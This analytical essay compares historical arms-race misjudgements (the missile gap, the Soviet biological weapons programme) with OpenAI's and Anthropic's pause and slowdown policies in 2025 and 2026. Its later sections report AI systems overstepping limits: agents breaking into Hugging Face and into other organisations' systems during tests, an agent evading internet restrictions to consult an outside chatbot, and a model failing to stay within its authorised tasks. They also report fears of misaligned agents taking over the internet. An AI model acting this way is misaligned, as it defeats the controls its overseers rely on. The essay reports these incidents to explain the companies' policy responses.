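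The search for missiles also led the United States to lose its best source of intelligence. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, replaced them. It returned usable film that August and first photographed an ICBM site in December. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was.

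The agencies gave up their forecast in September 1961. Their estimate that month, declassified in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Belfield and Ruhl, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear war, give the estimate as exactly four, but analysts reached that number later. Ellsberg put the American force at about 40, so the United States actually led by ten to one, while the agencies' estimate implied a lead of between 1.6 and four to one.

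The new evidence greatly improved the forecasts. In September 1961 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. Their earlier forecast for that date had been four to five times too high. They made the new forecast with good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where the Soviets were likely to put missiles. The Air Force still dissented and expected about 250 launchers.

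The Soviet threat to Europe was real, however. The same estimate put the number of medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's European allies. The agencies had expected about that many, though they had been badly wrong about the missiles that threatened the United States.

The correction did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos. It is hard to say how many were built because of the false forecasts, since the Soviet force really was growing by then, from 4 launchers to 91 in two years. Belfield and Ruhl blame the American sprint for hastening today's situation, in which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They also write that the truth about Soviet forces stayed secret for years. That is only partly right, because the columnist Joseph Alsop published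 the main finding in the *Washington Post* four days after the September estimate.

### Soviet biological weapons

The United States announced on 25 November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. It also helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons.

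American leaders had little evidence that the Soviet Union would comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow had opposed the treaty until 1971 and signed it in April 1972. According to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. The United States was therefore relying mainly on the Soviet signature.

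At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme violated international law from 1975, when the convention came into force. It grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, plus a testing island in the Aral Sea. Some factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

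The Soviet leaders' reasons for this are still unclear because the documents from the time remain classified. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks part of the pressure came from Soviet biologists. Their field was far behind the West's, and a military programme was a way to get genetic engineering into Soviet laboratories. If so, the American decision to stop may have had little to do with the Soviet decision to expand.

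The Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. For more than a year after the announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House learned of this only in early 1971 and shut the operation down by the middle of the year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision. The Soviet documents he cites never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards and so cannot establish what the leaders believed in 1971.

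Western governments got their first detailed inside account in late October 1989, almost 18 years after the decision, when the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories defected to Britain. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, a second major defector followed in 1992. This was Ken Alibek, who had been deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the research.

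The United States and Britain responded with diplomacy and did not restart their own programmes. In March 1990 they asked the Soviet government to end its work, and they raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to let inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so had collapsed by 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

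The United States lost less by this than one might expect from the size of the programme, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska. In the terms of the running example, its second-place value was high. Europe and China were within range, and they would have borne most of the harm from a mistake in which they had little say.

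### False alarms and exploited restraint

Belfield and Ruhl do not claim that every arms race is imaginary. They think American scientists were surely right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little anyone knew about the German programme. But they argue that governments should have worked harder to find out, and should have listened to dissenters such as the Army and Navy in the dispute over missiles. They expect AI to invite similar errors because software is harder to verify than missiles. Khrushchev led his rivals to spend heavily by faking progress in rockets, which are much easier to photograph. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist.

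In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl dismissed talk of an "AI gap" with China, pointing to the strength of the United States and its allies in chips, research and talent. Measurements since then also put China behind, but only by months. A lead that short can disappear during a pause, unlike the American lead over Germany.

Restraint has sometimes been exploited, and the Soviet biological programme is strong evidence of this. Some defence analysts also reject the idea that American arming drives rivals to arm. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites 1970s work by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found that the United States did not instigate its arms race with the Soviet Union. An article in War on the Rocks describes Cold War worries that the same idea, known as the action-reaction model, had led to deeply flawed American policy.

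If rivals mostly arm for reasons of their own, a leader should not expect its pause to slow them down. This is already true in the running example, where the rival never pauses. But racing would not provoke such rivals to speed up either, which removes one objection to racing.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a leader's speed can help its rivals even if it does not provoke them. Belfield and Ruhl argue that without the American sprint, the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets and built a bomb so quickly. The historian Houghton writes that the Soviet bomb came almost four years earlier than American experts expected, although American intelligence had judged the German programme correctly in 1944. Within a few years, the American government had at first overestimated Germany and then underestimated the Soviet Union.

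The United States discovered within a few years that it had overestimated Germany and the Soviet missile force, because it looked for weapons and did not find them. The Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for much longer, since a country that believes its rival has stopped has less reason to look. An AI company would probably notice sooner that a rival had exploited its pause, because the rival would want to sell what it had built, but a government running a secret military project would have no such reason to reveal it.

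Nobody can estimate from these cases how often governments misjudge their rivals, because historians and policy writers return to them for their spectacular errors and seldom write histories of correct estimates. Two of the three were false alarms, but a leader cannot infer from this how likely its own fear is to be false.

The three contests also differed from one another. A country with fewer missiles than its rival can build more, and it can still deter an attack if enough of them would survive, so falling behind in a stockpile is rarely final. Of the three, people saw only the bomb as a race to be first. Even then, the Allies mainly feared what Germany would do with a bomb, and slowing down would have done little to make their own work safer. An AI leader that pauses loses time but lowers the risk of catastrophe, and none of these governments faced that trade-off.

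## What AI companies did and promised in 2025 and 2026

Slowing down would have made the governments' programmes in those cases little safer, but it can reduce the danger of AI companies' work. In 2025 and 2026, two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had to decide when to slow down. Each published rules on how a rival's conduct would affect its own precautions, and each held back some of its work.

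### OpenAI's clause on a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements in the relevant area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

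OpenAI wrote in its blog post *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that after such a release by a rival, "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line. The permission is fairly narrow, though. It applies only after the rival's release, so fear that a rival is close would not be enough.

The clause comes closest to an expected-value calculation, though it concerns the danger to the world and not OpenAI's place in the race. OpenAI asks how much it would add to the risk a rival has already created, but every lab can find its own addition small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 percent chance of disaster and that looser safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. OpenAI might decide that this increase is not meaningful, but ten labs that reasoned the same way would together double the danger.

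The duty to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. If two labs both followed this clause, neither could become less protective than the other, so they could not push each other to lower their standards. A third lab without such a rule could still lead both to lower theirs.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety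 research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead. The promise applies when the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

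Requiring clear evidence of a lead comes closest to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, under which a leader pauses only if all its estimates of the probability of being overtaken are below the break-even point. If "clear evidence" had to exclude even remote possibilities, the requirement would amount to maximin. In the running example, a leader with a 20 percent chance of having only a 1-month margin would hardly have clear evidence of a lead. If it valued second place at 90, it should still take the 3-month pause by expected value, but a promise like Anthropic's would not oblige it to.

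A company that did only what this clause requires would race whenever its lead might be small, which is precautionary racing. But Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the listed commitments do not cover, though this is not a promise to pause that outsiders could hold it to.

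Anthropic also promises to delay its own work until its precautions are at least as good as its rivals', if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. This is how a lab behaves when it would like to hold back but needs to trust the others, and one careless competitor releases it from the promise. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and will then have to rely on its own judgement.

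| Clause | Evidence the company needs | What follows | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, careless rival | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its safeguards | Expected value, applied to total danger |
| Anthropic, clear lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained or its lead is no longer significant | Lowest expected value over a range |
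| Anthropic, careful rivals | All close competitors can show that they contain the risk | Anthropic must match their precautions, delaying if necessary | Cooperation if others cooperate |

A leader unsure of its margin will usually lack the evidence. In that case, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, but Anthropic has no duty to delay.

Another requirement in Anthropic's policy partly addresses the worry that a lab can always claim its lead is thin. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals already create much of the danger, it must report what it knows about how its models and precautions compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic can redact the public version, but people other than its chief executive would still see the claim.

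Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the update the most significant so far. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer pushed for the change, argues that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it if other developers made no similar promises. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The new policy includes the exception for competition, so Anthropic can now use it without an amendment.

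### Calls to slow down

Leaders of AI companies had already discussed a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was open to one if everyone joined. Amodei also wanted more time, but thought it was hard to slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology.

By September, Amodei was more insistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to help build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not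 have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

His main claim about the benefit was that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability, spent on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. He gave no figure for the reduction. By his own rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Direct estimates put the American lead over China at about six to nine months, so the United States could not gain a year or two alone unless its lead were much longer than estimated.

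Amodei therefore proposed a three-step plan that mostly requires cooperation. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

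The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed all of Dario Amodei's plan. Both could agree that the industry should slow down without committing their own companies to go first.

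President Trump refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that would value second place at close to nothing, which in the running example lowers the break-even probability for a 3-month pause to 7 percent. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was also hostile, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

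On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It would mainly help a leader unsure of its rivals by making their safety practices easier to check.

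thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but finds that they have not given them full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The information a company withholds for this reason is also what a rival would need to judge how far ahead or behind it is.

### Suspicions about motives

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and it listed in November. Outlook India described a tension between calling for restraint and raising money for stronger models. Alberto mentions that some readers saw the essay as marketing, though he prefers to judge the argument on its merits.

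Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more critical, calling an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did so "a pledge that never has to be kept". Others suspect that the established labs want rules that would keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would regulate it.

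These motives are a reason to give the companies' statements less weight than their actions. But the motives do not explain everything, because slowing down also has commercial costs. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so this warning is better evidence than an essay would be that Anthropic considers the cost real.

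### What the companies held back

OpenAI's first slowdown of the summer followed the Hugging Face break-in and affected only part of its work. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had meanwhile concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

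Anthropic slowed down in the same month. It reported in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

OpenAI went further in late September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did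 not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

Incidents and failed tests prompted most of these decisions. No company announced that it had measured its lead and found it large enough to allow a pause. A company that waits for an incident pauses when its systems look dangerous, whether or not its lead is large.

### The delay announced in November

Anthropic's next slowdown did not follow an incident. Amodei announced it in a second essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company might extend the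 delay if the work was not good enough by January.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model by more than six weeks but continued smaller-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also held back the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse better.

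Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check any of this, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when the safety work is finished. But the critic finds one piece of supporting evidence in Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October. It already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining for "more than a month", so Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay.

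Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's figures support him. If a model stays on top for a median of seven weeks and is equally likely to lose first place in any week, it would lose first place about 45 percent of the time during a complete six-week halt. Using the method of the running example, the halt is worthwhile only if that chance is below 6 percent when second place is valued at 40, or below 27 percent when it is valued at 90.

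By those invented numbers, Anthropic should not have waited. Perhaps it thinks its work is more dangerous than the work in the example, or that its lead is longer than the median. The most likely explanation is that delaying one stage of training sets a company back much less than stopping everything.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants first place because, he argues, good practices spread more readily from a leading company, as other companies copy whatever helps it recruit staff and win customers.

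That argument makes second place less valuable to Anthropic, but perhaps only slightly. Amodei admits that the effect works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi goes further and doubts that running both races at once is worthwhile. He also thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

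Anthropic is also testing a rule that limits speed directly. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

The effect of a waiting period would depend on how quickly one model follows another. If each generation takes four months and cannot start until the waiting period for the last one ends, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. If a generation took only one month, the longer wait would make the cycle three to four times as long, so the rule would slow the fastest takeoffs most. In practice, older models would continue the research during the wait, which would weaken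 the effect.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. They wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals could use them to estimate how far ahead or behind they are, and a lab that found itself behind might become less careful unless the labs had agreed on a pace.

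### What the slowdowns cost

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", but the public record is too coarse to show how large it was. The table compares positions before and after each slowdown, using Epoch AI's index for the summer and Artificial Analysis's index from September on.

| Slowdown | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks in August | Level with Anthropic in the summer, 161.3 to 161.0 | GPT-6 Astra starts to reach customers on 3 September and shares first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September, both on 53 |
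| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments in August | Level with OpenAI in the summer | Claude Opus 5.5 comes out on 22 September and is first with 58 on 29 September |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models in late September and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Shares first place on 7 September | Anthropic leads on 29 September; in November first place passes from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Fable 5.2 |
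| Anthropic delays pretraining from November to January | Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, takes first place | Any effect would appear in 2027 |

Neither company visibly lost ground after August. OpenAI did lose first place after its September pause, but the pause cannot have been the original cause, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only two days after the incident that led to the pause and must have trained the model before then. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably set OpenAI back somewhat, since it had no October release to compete with Google's new models.

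This lag between training and release makes all the comparisons unreliable. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's dangers in early August, so the model's score in September is little evidence about the training that the company paused that month. A model's rank can also change because the test changes. Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index on 7 September, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

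The August slowdowns also overlapped. When two close rivals slow down together, neither has to lose its place, much as in the joint pause between the two labs. The steady rankings therefore cannot show what either would have lost by slowing down alone.

Google is a better test of what happens when a rival keeps going. Between mid-October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google claims the last of them, Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Anthropic's delay had begun by then, but the delayed model was still months from release, so the delay did not contribute to Google's gains in that period.

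Amodei did roughly estimate how much of its lead Anthropic lost in an earlier delay. The company held its Mythos model back from general release between February and June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes him as saying in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and it mostly concerns the commercial lead. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally and train the next one, so its margin, which counts unreleased systems, may not shrink at all.

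Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the November delay was announced, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic's rapid progress also continued after the August slowdown, as METR still put its pace in October at about double the old one. At that pace, a full six-week halt would give up as much progress as Anthropic once made in three months.

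None of these slowdowns happened during a fast takeoff, when slowing down could put a company much further behind. If two companies were equally capable and one stopped completely for six weeks, the other would end up about 1.3 times as capable if capability doubled every four months, and 2.6 times as capable if it doubled every month.
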